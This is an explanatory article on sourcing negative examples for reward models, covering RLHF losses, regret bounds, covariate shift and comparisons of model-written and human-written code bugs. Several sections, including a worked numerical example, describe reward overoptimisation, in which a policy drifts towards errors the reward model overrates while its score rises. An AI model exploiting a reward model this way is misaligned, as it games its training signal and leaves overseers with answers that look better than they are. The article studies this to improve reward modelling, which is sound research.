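# Should reward models be trained on the policy's own errors or on errors written by people?

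## What is a reward model, and where do its negatives come from?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a candidate answer to a prompt, with higher numbers for better answers. Developers use one when they have no formula for quality and people cannot judge every answer. Reward models became standard for language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained on those predictions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

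A reward model learns what is bad from examples of bad answers, called negatives. Developers can collect the language model's own mistakes or pay people to write bad answers. Sampling a model takes little besides computing time, while writing bad answers takes hours of human work. A reward model may also learn different things from the two kinds of negatives.

### Policy, reward model, verifier, critic

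The policy is the language model being improved. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. Here the situation is the prompt and, in the usual RLHF set-up, the action is the whole answer. According to the RLHF Book, an online textbook, the reward model is typically a second language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into a score. This score approximates the gold reward, a measure that people trust, which may be a suite of tests, an expert's judgement or, in some experiments, a larger reference model.

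A verifier is a reward model that predicts whether an output is correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built one for school arithmetic. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a fine-tuned language model, labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict these labels. Such a verifier is an outcome reward model because its labels depend only on the final answer. A process reward model judges each step of the reasoning instead. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained one on 800,000 step-level labels and scored each solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities that its steps were correct.

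Unlike a reward model, which returns a number, a critic writes out the faults it finds in an answer. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic called CriticGPT to comment on code. CriticGPT was itself a policy, with its own reward model to score its critiques. Training it still required faulty programs, so the question of where faults come from applies to critics too.

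### The two training losses

Most reward models learn from pairs. Each example holds a prompt x, a preferred answer y+ and a rejected answer y-. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, makes the probability that y+ beats y- depend only on the difference between their scores:

`P(y+ beats y-) = sigmoid(r(x, y+) - r(x, y-))`

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and gives one half when the two scores are equal. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable, which is the same as minimising

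`loss = -log sigmoid(r(x, y+) - r(x, y-))`

The loss is 0.69 when the two answers have equal scores. It falls to 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 when it trails by 2. The size of the correction from a pair equals the probability the model still assigns to the wrong order. At a lead of 5 points that probability is under 1%, so a negative that the model already scores far below its partner has almost no further effect. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change it. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the zero level of a reward arbitrary for each prompt.

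Verifiers usually learn from single answers with the binary cross-entropy loss. The model outputs a probability p that the answer is correct, the label z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the loss is

`loss = -[z log p + (1 - z) log(1 - p)]`

For a wrong answer, only the last term is nonzero. A verifier that gives a wrong answer a 90% chance of being right has a loss of 2.30, compared with 0.11 if it gives that answer a 10% chance.

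Under cross-entropy, a negative is a wrong answer, but in a preference pair it is only worse than its partner. The RLHF Book points out that both answers in a pair may be correct, or both wrong. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. An answer ranked in the middle was the negative in some of those pairs and the preferred answer in others.

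### What the scores are for

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which samples n answers from the policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, leaving the policy unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the scores are used to update the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers normally maximise the average of `r(x, y)` minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from its starting point. A larger β keeps the policy closer to that starting point. A reward model can also guide generation before an answer is finished, for instance by scoring the reasoning so far and dropping the weakest branches of a search. All three uses can lead to overoptimisation, the point at which the reward model's score keeps rising while the gold reward falls. Cobbe and colleagues observed this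 in best-of-n, where accuracy improved up to about 400 samples per problem and then declined. The three uses expose a reward model to rather different outputs, which may affect what it has to learn.

### One question and its faulty answers

McAleese and colleagues reproduce a small programming task that shows where negatives can come from. The user wants a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the folder /safedir. A sound answer could look like this:

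```python
import os

def open_safe(path):
    full = os.path.realpath(path)
    if os.path.commonpath([full, "/safedir"]) != "/safedir":
        raise PermissionError(path)
    return open(full)
```

The function first works out where the path really leads, following any links, and then checks that /safedir contains the result.

ChatGPT answered the task with a weaker check: it tested whether the absolute path starts with the text of the folder's name, so a file in /safedir_old passes. If ChatGPT is the policy in training, this answer is a policy-sampled negative, meaning a bad output from the model that the reward model will judge. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning on 24,000 programming problems. It kept the programs the model wrote during training and treated each one that failed any test as a negative.

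Suppose instead that an older, smaller model had answered, and had checked the path exactly as the user typed it. The path /safedir/../etc/passwd would pass the check, even though the two dots lead back out of the folder. If that answer is used to train a reward model for ChatGPT, it is an other-model negative. Whether a negative counts as the policy's own error or another model's depends on which policy the reward model goes on to score. Zhu and colleagues also used their reward model to train a 14-billion-parameter policy, and for that policy the 8-billion-parameter model's failures are another model's mistakes. Common usage is looser than limiting "on-policy" to data from the current policy. The RLHF Book notes that "on-policy" preference data often means data from the current family of models.

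A person could also write a bad answer from scratch, producing a human-written negative. For example, a hurried programmer might check that /safedir contains a file with the requested name, but then open whatever path the user gave. A request for /etc/notes.txt would then succeed whenever /safedir has its own notes.txt. Nobody has to commission such negatives, because programmers write faulty code in their ordinary work. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) mined preference pairs from merged GitHub commits, the public record of changes to shared code, though we can no longer assume that a person wrote every line in recent commits.

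Spoiling an existing answer takes less work than writing a wrong one from scratch. For example, if someone replaces `realpath` with `abspath` in the correct function, it no longer follows links, so a link inside /safedir that points to the forbidden file will open it. This is an inserted error, a fault that a person adds while leaving the rest unchanged. Most of CriticGPT's training data came from contractors who did this to ChatGPT's code. McAleese and colleagues asked them to describe each bug as if they had caught it in code review, and to check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. Although a model wrote the rest of the answer, it belongs with the human-written negatives because a person wrote the mistake, which is the part that a reward model has to recognise.

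Finally, a program can make negatives by altering correct answers. Replacing `!=` with `==` in the correct function makes it refuse every file inside the folder and open every file outside it. This is a constructed negative, and the method needs very little labour. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes 7,358 such bugs, each made by changing one place in a reference solution to a basic Python problem. The changes swapped operators, shifted constants by one or dropped conditions, and the set includes only programs that failed at least one hidden test. A careless procedure can leave clues behind, so comments that would reveal the bug were removed from Code-Preference-Pairs, a dataset that *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) uses. Construction also works outside code. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) changed single facts in image captions,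 such as a fence's colour from red to blue, and produced 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core. A prompted language model can also write the bad version, but it brings in its own style.

### The author of an error and the person who labels it

All of this classifies negatives by who made the mistake, which is separate from who noticed it. Discussions of "human data" often confuse the two. McAleese and colleagues tested their critics on two sets of programs: Human Inserted Bugs, where contractors had added the faults, and Human Detected Bugs, where ChatGPT had made the mistake and a person had spotted it. However many people marked the startswith answer as wrong, it would still be a policy-sampled negative with a human label, so it would belong in the second set.

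| Training data | Who made the error | Who or what marked it | Kind of negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT comparisons, Ouyang and colleagues | Mostly the supervised model from which reinforcement learning starts | Contractors who ranked answers | Policy-sampled, at least at the start |
| Arithmetic verifier, Cobbe and colleagues | The policy | A check of the final answer | Policy-sampled |
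| Step labels, Lightman and colleagues | The policy | Contractors, step by step | Policy-sampled |
| CodeScaler, Zhu and colleagues | An 8-billion-parameter model during training | Unit tests | Policy-sampled or other-model, depending on the policy scored |
| CriticGPT's edited code, McAleese and colleagues | Contractors | The same contractors | Human-written (inserted error) |
| Edited captions, Li and colleagues | A program | The program, since the edit makes the caption worse | Constructed |

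Judging by published descriptions, most human feedback datasets resemble the InstructGPT comparisons, though leading developers keep their own preference data private. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) defines human feedback as people's evaluations of model outputs, and the collection screens reproduced in the RLHF Book show a labeller choosing between two replies from a model. A company that spends heavily on human feedback has usually bought human judgements of model errors, so its success is little evidence about errors that people write.

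Labels can be unreliable whether a person or the policy made the error. They can come from annotators, experts, other models or automatic checks, and *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes preference data as noisy and often based on language models' judgments. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Cobbe and colleagues knew that their automatic check passed some solutions that reached the right number through bad reasoning.

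Authorship and quality are hardest to tell apart when people write every good example and the policy writes every bad one. A reward model can then learn a source shortcut, which means it scores outputs by who wrote them instead of how good they are. Li and colleagues trained a small reward model on such pairs, with human captions as the good examples and the policy's captions of the same images as the bad ones. It scored 36% on a benchmark of paired answers, worse than guessing.

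A fair comparison therefore has to keep the labelling the same and vary only the source of the errors. It would use two equally large sets of wrong answers to programming tasks like the /safedir one, one sampled from the policy and the other written by programmers. Both sets would be marked with equal care and paired with the same correct answers. The open question is whether a reward model trained on the policy's errors ranks that policy's new answers more accurately than one trained on the programmers' errors, and whether it also leads the policy to write better code.

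## Why might a reward model need to see the policy's own errors?

Optimisation pushes a policy towards the answers that the reward model scores highest, so the reward model's mistakes do the most harm on the answers the optimised policy writes. This is the main argument for training on the policy's own errors. It has a short proof, which also shows when the argument fails.

### The regret bound

Let g be the gold reward and r the learned reward, and write `E_p[g]` for the average gold reward of the answers that a policy p produces. Suppose that, among all the policies training could reach, p has the highest average learned reward and p* has the highest average gold reward. The regret is the quality lost by optimising r instead of g:

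`regret = E_p*[g] - E_p[g]`

Adding and subtracting the learned reward of both policies splits the regret into three parts:

`regret = E_p*[g - r] + (E_p*[r] - E_p[r]) + E_p[r - g]`

The part in brackets can't be positive, because no policy has a higher average learned reward than p. Dropping it leaves an upper bound:

`regret <= E_p*[g - r] + E_p[r - g]`

The term `E_p*[g - r]` measures how far the reward model underrates the answers of the best policy. The term `E_p[r - g]` measures how far it overrates the answers of p, the policy trained on it. Bad answers with high scores increase the second term only if p produces them. Wrong scores on bad answers that neither policy produces don't affect the bound, however many there are.

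A KL penalty doesn't change the argument, because it depends only on the policy and so cancels when the same policy is valued under r and under g. Tang, Chen and He (2026) use this cancellation in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* to show that the gap between a policy's learned value and its true value equals the average reward error on its own outputs. The arbitrary zero level of pairwise rewards doesn't matter either, because a constant added to every score for a prompt cancels between the two terms. The argument depends on whether the reward model scores p's answers too high relative to those of p*.

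Developers can't compute the overrating term directly, since that would take gold rewards for everything the policy writes. They can measure error on labelled training data, and Tang and colleagues connect the two. The average error on the policy's outputs is at most C times the root-mean-square error on the training data, where C grows as the policy's outputs move away from those data:

`C = square root of the training-data average of (policy probability / training probability)^2`

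For example, suppose one type of error makes up 1% of the reward model's training data and 30% of the policy's outputs. C is then about 3.1. If the reward model gives this error a score of 1 when it deserves 0, and scores everything else correctly, its root-mean-square error on the training data is 0.1. The bound allows an average error of up to 0.31 on the policy's outputs, and the actual figure is 0.30. If the training distribution excludes the error, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Tang and colleagues bound C by the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for answers, so sampling from the right policy on unrepresentative prompts solves only part of the problem.

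More data of the same kind may not improve the policy. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) construct a problem with four possible answers in which the reward model can represent the true reward. As comparisons accumulate, the standard fit approaches the truth when measured on the kinds of comparison in the data. Yet a policy that always picks the top-scoring answer has an expected regret of at least 0.1 at every sample size above one. This happens because an answer that the data barely cover has a noisy estimate, and picking the top score favours estimates that happen to be too high.

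The same paper avoids this problem without new negatives. Its pessimistic method values each policy at the low end of the range that the data allow, which lowers the value given to unfamiliar answers. In their four-answer problem, regret then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The regret bound shows why this works. If scores never exceed the gold reward, the remaining danger is underrating the best answers, so the data have to cover good answers instead of the policy's errors. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao warn that their algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks. They suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy has a similar effect, which is probably true only while the policy stays close to it.

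### Today's errors and the later policy

In the regret bound, p is the policy after optimisation. When a developer collects negatives, p doesn't exist yet, and what it will be depends on the reward model that those negatives will train. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy has a known form:

`p(y | x) is proportional to p0(y | x) * exp(r(x, y) / β)`

Here p0 is the starting policy. If one answer scores 2 points higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 7 at β = 1, and about 22,000 at β = 0.2. An error too rare to appear in a few thousand samples today can therefore be common after training. Negatives from today's policy are only a proxy for the errors that matter, and they become a worse proxy as the policy changes.

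Nishikawa and Suzuki (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards*, analyze how much stale samples, drawn from an earlier policy, can hinder learning. They model reasoning in which one difficulty appears only after another is solved, as when the details of a proof emerge only after someone finds the right theorem. Each deeper part of the reward is confined to a smaller region of possible answers, and samples from outside that region carry no information about that part. The starting policy reaches the deep regions exponentially rarely. Training on early feedback moves the policy towards them, so its next batch of answers provides information about the next difficulty for training the reward model.

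Fresh sampling makes learning much faster when the KL penalty is weak or absent. Regret then falls roughly as n^(-(γ - 1)/(2γ + 1)), where n is the number of reward observations and γ > 1 sets how fast the deeper parts lose value. At γ = 2 the exponent is -1/5, so halving regret takes 32 times as many observations. If every answer comes from the starting policy, regret may fall only logarithmically. If it fell as 1/log n, halving it would require squaring the number of observations, for instance from a thousand to a million.

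The theorem's model is heavily stylised. Answers are endless strings of bits, the starting policy picks each bit at random, and the nested structure is an assumption. Real language models start far from random. The theorem also covers only stale samples, not human-written answers, which can contain errors that a weak starting policy would almost never produce. For example, a mathematician can write a proof that fails only at its last step. If the reasoning applies to language models at all, it favours sampling new answers from the policy as training proceeds over relying on a single early batch of policy-sampled negatives.

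### What the negatives teach

The choice of negatives also affects what a score means. Li and colleagues show this for an idealised reward model that can assign any score to any answer and learns from positives paired with independent negatives. Take two answers, a and b. Training presents a as the positive and b as the negative with a frequency equal to a's density among the positives times b's density among the negatives. The reverse pairing has its own frequency. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability that a beats b equals a's actual share of wins in these pairings. One scoring rule achieves this for every pair at once, up to a scaling factor:

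`score(y) = log(density of y among positives / density of y among negatives) + constant`

An answer's score is the log of its share of the positives divided by its share of the negatives. Suppose correct answers make up 98% of the positives and, through labelling mistakes, 2% of the negatives. They score log 49, or 3.9. Suppose also that some error slips into 1% of the positives but makes up only 0.01% of the negatives, because the people writing negatives rarely think of it. It scores log 100, or 4.6, which is higher than the correct answers.

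Li and colleagues give another example, in which each image caption has a topic and is either accurate or inaccurate. If the negatives are captions taken from other images, accuracy is equally common among positives and negatives and cancels out of the ratio, so the ideal score measures only whether the topic fits the picture. If each negative is instead the original caption with its accuracy flipped, the accurate version scores higher. When 90% of the original captions are accurate, the difference is log 9, or 2.2 points, even though the inaccurate caption is the positive in a tenth of the pairs.

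The formula also shows where a source shortcut comes from. Suppose the policy writes every answer and labels divide them into positives and negatives. The policy's probability of writing an answer then appears in both densities and cancels, which leaves the log odds that the answer is labelled correct, plus a constant for each prompt. Now keep the policy's correct answers as positives but let people write the negatives. The probabilities no longer cancel, and the score gains an extra term:

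`log(probability that the policy writes y / probability that a person writes y)`

This bonus is largest for answers that are typical of the policy and untypical of people, including the policy's characteristic mistakes. The overrating term concerns these same answers. If the positive examples come from people and the negative examples come from the policy, the bonus changes sign and penalises answers that sound like the policy, whether or not they are correct.

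If people write both the right and the wrong answers, the probabilities of their writing each answer also cancel, and the ideal score is again the log odds of correctness. So the formula supports taking positives and negatives from the same source, which needn't be the policy. Matching the two sets on a single trait, such as length, doesn't ensure that the probabilities cancel. In one of the paper's examples, half the answers in each set are short and half are long, yet the ratio still depends on length because length and content are related differently in the two sets.

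The paper acknowledges limits to its result. The proof requires that any answer that can appear among the positives can also appear among the negatives, and vice versa. The paper's own negatives break this condition, and perfect labels would too, because no answer could then be both a positive and a negative. The formula also leaves out pairs in which the negative is an edited copy of its own positive. These pairs carry an eighth of the weight in the paper's training setup, and including them in its two-answer example lowers the ideal score gap from 2.8 to 2.4. When an answer with an inserted error is paired with its original, the negative also depends on the positive, so the formula doesn't strictly apply.

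A real reward model also can't assign arbitrary scores. Li and colleagues trained a single linear layer on top of a frozen network. For an idealised version of that layer with a fixed penalty on its weights, they show that the average difference between positives and negatives sets the direction of the scores, with each pair weighted in proportion to the probability that the model still gets it wrong. The negatives still affect the reward, but the model no longer computes the exact ratio.

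Even in the ideal case, the score reflects how little an answer resembles the negatives, not how serious its faults are. Li and colleagues infer that a reward model should rank the policy's answers better if its negatives come from the policy's own errors. They call this a design hypothesis and test it in their experiments.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of a policy's answers are correct, 30% contain an error typical of the policy, and 10% contain an error typical of people. Reward model A was trained on errors typical of people, and reward model B was trained on the policy's errors. This example shows how a test can lead someone to choose the wrong reward model.

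| Type of answer | Share of the policy's outputs | A accepts | B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Policy-typical error | 30% | 90% | 10% |
| Human-typical error | 10% | 5% | 30% |

A developer who tests both models on right answers and human-written errors will choose model A. Model A accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects 95% of the errors, so its balanced accuracy (the average of these two rates) is 92.5%. Model B also accepts 90% of the right answers but rejects only 70% of the errors, so its balanced accuracy is 80%.

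The result reverses when the two models filter the policy's outputs. A accepts 81.5% of the outputs. Right answers make up 54 of those percentage points, policy-typical errors 27 and human-typical errors 0.5, so 66% of what A accepts is correct. B accepts 60% of the outputs, and 90% of those are correct. A test that used the policy's own wrong answers would have predicted this, because A's balanced accuracy on it would have been 61% and B's 88%.

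If the policy still erred 40% of the time but made mostly human-typical errors, A would filter better than B. With these acceptance rates, the two filter equally well when about 24% of the policy's errors are policy-typical.

Filtering leaves the policy unchanged, while reinforcement learning lets it exploit a weakness. Suppose A gives right answers a score of 1, policy-typical errors 1.2 and human-typical errors -1. The formula for the optimal policy multiplies the share of each type by exp(r/β) and rescales the shares so that they sum to one:

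| Strength of optimisation | Right | Policy-typical error | Human-typical error | Average score from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.86 |
| β = 1.8 | 62% | 35% | 3% | 1.00 |
| β = 1 | 61% | 37% | 1% | 1.05 |
| β = 0.2 | 42% | 58% | under 1% | 1.12 |
| β = 0.1 | 21% | 79% | under 1% | 1.16 |

At first, optimisation helps a little, because it removes the human-typical errors that A detects. Once these are nearly gone, the 0.2-point advantage of the policy-typical error moves the policy towards that error. The average score keeps rising while correctness falls, which is overoptimisation. Without any KL penalty, the policy would write nothing but its typical error. If the gold reward is 1 for a right answer and -1 for a wrong one, the regret would then be 2 points, close to the upper bound of 2.2.

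B has to score the human-typical error below a right answer, but the score doesn't have to be very low. If B gives right answers 1, policy-typical errors -1 and human-typical errors 0.2, the policy is right 99.7% of the time at β = 0.2. Suppose instead that B scores the human-typical error 1.2. Correctness still rises to 69% at β = 0.2, but it drops to 45% at β = 0.1, where the human-typical error has grown from a tenth of the policy's outputs to more than half. A sample of the starting policy's errors would contain few examples of this error. Under strong optimisation, B needs to score uncommon errors correctly too, and people may be a useful source of examples.

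### If the reward model has learned the true criterion

The best objection to all of this is that a reward model doesn't need any particular kind of incorrect example if it has learned what makes an answer correct. If r equals g, or differs from it only by a constant for each prompt, the two terms of the regret bound cancel and the regret is zero. In the /safedir task, a reward model that could work out where a path really leads would reject the startswith check whether or not it had seen one before. Even if r is only within ε of g on every answer, the regret is at most 2ε, whoever wrote the training errors. But this guarantee requires accuracy on every answer, because the average error can be small even when the error is large on answers that the policy later favours.

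Statistical theory supports part of this objection. Covariate shift occurs when inputs change between training and use but the correct label for each input stays the same. Moving from human-written errors to the policy's errors fits this description, as long as annotators apply the same standard to both. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) study models that are well specified, meaning that some setting of their parameters reproduces the true relationship between inputs and labels. They show that with enough data, ordinary training on the original data gives these models a worst-case error within a constant factor of the lowest that any method could achieve using the same data.

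Even with the optimal method, the original data can be much less useful than data from the new distribution. In the paper's linear-regression case, with 100 inputs, shifting the mean of each input by one standard deviation doubles the error bound, and shifting it by three standard deviations multiplies the bound by ten. Offsetting that tenfold increase would take about ten times as much training data. So human-written negatives may be an inefficient way to train a well-specified reward model, but enough of them will work.

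The training data must also vary in every respect that affects the label. Suppose all the negatives for the /safedir task come from replacing `realpath` with `abspath`. A reward model can separate these from correct functions either by checking whether `realpath` appears or by determining which files the function would open. Both rules fit the data perfectly, however many edits of this kind are added. But a function that calls `realpath` and then checks only whether the result starts with "/safedir" would satisfy the first rule and still open files in /safedir_old. Ge and colleagues assume there is no such ambiguity. One example of the policy's actual mistake would resolve the ambiguity here, whether it came from the policy or from a programmer who thought of the mistake.

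A reward model is misspecified if it can't represent the true criterion. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain overoptimisation as covariate shift combined with misspecification. Training on the starting policy's answers finds the parameters that fit those answers best, but after the policy changes, other parameters would usually fit its new answers better. Even unlimited data from the starting policy can't close this gap, because more data only bring the model closer to the best fit for the starting policy's answers. The error carries over into the policy updates, so training may never reach the best policy. Ge and colleagues prove that ordinary training of a misspecified model can settle on the wrong solution in cases where weighting the data towards the new distribution would give the right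 one.

Ackermann and colleagues apply such weights to reward models, which requires the probability of each answer under both the old policy and the new one. Language models can compute these probabilities for sampled answers. Nobody knows how likely a person was to write a given mistake, so human-written negatives can't be corrected in the same way. Policy-sampled negatives are therefore easier to reuse after the policy changes.

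Ge and colleagues argue that large models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified, whereas Ackermann and colleagues assume that the human reward generally lies outside what a reward model can represent. Neither position has been proved, and model size alone doesn't show which is right. Ge and colleagues cite a result that unweighted training is suboptimal under covariate shift for some very flexible models. An approximately well-specified model may also not be good enough under strong optimisation, since an advantage of 0.2 points was enough to ruin the policy in the worked example.

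The objection that a reward model doesn't need to see the policy's own errors is most convincing for reward models that check an answer by working through it, and for tasks where people can list the ways to fail. It is weaker for a model that relies on surface patterns, because the patterns it learns depend on which errors it has seen. Most learned reward models probably fall in between, so there is reason to train them on the policy's own errors unless human-written errors teach the same distinctions.

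## Do errors written by people resemble the errors models make?

The case for policy-sampled negatives depends on the assumption that models make mistakes people wouldn't write. For code, this is partly true. Models overlook many of the same special cases as programmers, but they also produce some bugs that a programmer would rarely leave in finished work.

### Bugs in generated code

The most detailed classification covers models that are now obsolete. In *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024) examined 333 faulty Python functions written by CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex, the model behind the original GitHub Copilot. Each model had to complete a function from an open-source project, given its first line and a short description. The researchers drew their sample from 1,997 functions that had failed tests. They excluded tasks that depended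 on other parts of the project, because even a programmer might have lacked the information to do them. Two researchers sorted the bugs independently and a third settled disagreements, yielding ten patterns. Some functions fit several patterns, so the shares below are percentages of all labels rather than of functions.

| Pattern | What goes wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | The code does something other than what the description asks | 20.8% |
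| Missing corner case | The code works except in some special cases | 15.3% |
| Hallucinated object | The code calls a function that doesn't exist | 9.6% |
| Silly mistake | The code is redundant, for example with the same statement in both branches of a condition | 9.6% |
| Incomplete generation | The function is empty or stops partway | 9.6% |
| Wrong attribute | The code uses a property that an object doesn't have | 8.6% |
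| Non-prompted consideration | The code adds a step that nobody requested | 8.2% |
| Prompt-biased code | The code works only for the example in the description | 6.5% |
| Syntax error | The code breaks the rules of the language | 6.1% |
| Wrong input type | The code passes the wrong type of data to a function | 5.9% |

Tambon and colleagues argue that people rarely call undefined functions, use attributes that don't exist or write conditions with identical branches. The patterns that contain these errors make up 28% of the labels. They also argue that people rarely add things the task didn't request. In one example, Codex had to list a program's option flags and sorted them first, although the description hadn't mentioned any order. They thought misinterpretations and missing corner cases, which together make up 36% of the labels, were closer to human errors.

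However, they had no sample of human bugs to compare with. Their claims about rarity rely on their own judgement and a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners. Some of the difference may also exist because people correct certain errors before anyone else sees them. Code editors flag an undefined function while the programmer is still typing, so this mistake seldom reaches a shared repository, even if people make it often. Negatives mined from repositories would therefore contain few examples of it, and a contractor trying to insert a subtle bug would have no reason to choose one that an editor catches.

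The mix also varied between models. Missing corner cases made up 6% of CodeGen's labels but 24% of Codex's, the strongest of the three models. Syntax errors and silly mistakes together accounted for 24% of CodeGen's labels and 11% of Codex's. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that even different sizes of the same model tend to make different types of bug on the same task, which is a reason to be careful with negatives taken from other models. It also reports that models' bugs often overlap with common human errors, probably because models learn from human code that contains mistakes. The evidence on whether Codex's errors resemble people's is mixed. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites both the ten patterns above and an earlier analysis in which Codex shared common mistakes with human programmers.

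### Newer models

More recent work still finds a difference, at least by automated measures. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares functions from open-source projects with versions that OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote from the same descriptions, giving 787,562 pairs in Python, Java and C. Static analysers, which look for suspicious patterns in code without running it, flagged more problems typical of mature projects in the human code and more simple, repetitive problems, such as unused parameters, in the models' code. An earlier version of the study, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), also found more leftover debugging code in the models' functions. The models' code had more security problems, and more severe ones, in Python and Java, but the human code had more of the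 severe memory errors in C.

A warning from an analyser isn't a failed test, though, and an unused parameter may do no harm, so these results are weak evidence on whether models' wrong answers differ from people's. The comparison is also between published human code, which programmers may have revised many times, and a model's attempt from a short description. Improta and colleagues later tried a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks and found defects in about two thirds of them and security problems in about a third. They chose these tasks from those most likely to cause trouble, so the rates are probably much lower on ordinary code.

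The study also found that models' code differs from people's in style. A reward model could therefore learn to score code by whether a person or a model wrote it, even if both made the same errors.

The evidence of overlap is better for current models. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 cases in which an accepted change to an open-source project contained a defect that a later change repaired. The median time between the two changes was 88 days. In one case, a contributor changed how Pytest, a testing tool, recognises a separate Python installation. The new code looked for a standard marker file, but the package manager conda doesn't create one, so Pytest began treating files in installed packages as the user's own tests.

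Eleven current models then attempted the original tasks without any information about the defect. On average they completed 60.7% of the tasks, but they both completed the task and avoided the defect in only 14.8%, so about three quarters of their otherwise successful solutions failed the tests for the original programmer's mistake. Claude Opus 5 did best on the combined measure, at 24.5%. When the models were given a description of the defect, their average success rate was 91.2%, so the main difficulty was noticing the problem. For omissions like these, a programmer's mistakes may be as useful for training a reward model as the policy's own. But every case in the benchmark started with a human mistake, so it can't reveal errors that only models make.

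### When a difference matters

People and models can make the same error at different rates without much effect on a reward model. In the /safedir task, working out which files the function would open exposes both ChatGPT's mistake and the inserted `abspath` bug. If a reward model learns that check from either set of errors, the other set adds little.

A reward model that has learned only to follow a program's logic could give a high score to code that calls a nonexistent function, because the rest of the code may be perfect. People can easily write such errors once they know that the policy makes them, so the developer needs to look at the policy's failures but doesn't necessarily have to train on them.

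The bigger risk comes from errors that nobody thinks to write. Someone asked to write a wrong answer to the option-flags task would probably leave out a flag or return the wrong one. They would be unlikely to sort the list as a deliberate mistake, because sorting makes the answer look tidier. Collecting more human-written negatives won't help if none of the writers thinks of sorting, and a policy in training could learn to sort more often if the reward model gives tidy answers higher scores.

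To find out whether a reward model has learned the necessary check, researchers have to train it on errors from one source and test it on errors from another, because a list of error types can't show this. Most such experiments use constructed negatives, so their results apply to errors written by people only by analogy. McAleese and colleagues provide a more direct comparison in their work on CriticGPT, which used both inserted and naturally occurring bugs.

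### Artificial and real bugs

Bug detectors are verifiers that look for faults in code. In *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021) trained one to find and fix small bugs in Python functions. A program made the training bugs by replacing a variable, swapping two arguments, or changing an operator or a constant. To test the detector on real code, the researchers collected 2,374 bugs of the same types from public repositories, where programmers had made and later fixed them.

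A detector trained on randomly inserted bugs scored 69.4% on new artificial examples but only 21.2% on the real bugs, where it had to both locate and repair the fault. The mix of bug types explains almost none of this drop, although it did differ. Wrong comparison operators, for example, made up 17% of the real bugs and 8% of the artificial ones. If the best detector had located each type of real bug as often as the artificial version, it would have found about 83% of the real bugs, but it found only 33.5%. It located 96% of the artificial wrong assignment operators and 20% of the real ones.

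So matching the categories of error isn't enough, because where people make mistakes and the code around those mistakes also matter. The drop may also occur because real bugs are harder to spot. A bug in a public repository has usually survived the programmer's own testing, while a random edit can be obvious.

Allamanis and colleagues therefore trained a second model to insert bugs that the detector would miss. Accuracy on real bugs rose to 24.2%, and to 26.4% when they also varied the surrounding code, for instance by renaming variables. Accuracy on artificial bugs barely changed, so a test on those alone wouldn't have shown most of the second model's benefit. The second model's bugs still didn't resemble people's very closely. For example, swapped arguments were twice as common among them as among real bugs. In *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs*, Ibrahimzada,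 Chen and colleagues (2023) also made artificial bugs harder to detect, by prompting a language model to change the parts of a program that a detector weighted least. Detectors missed these bugs more often than those from two other tools.

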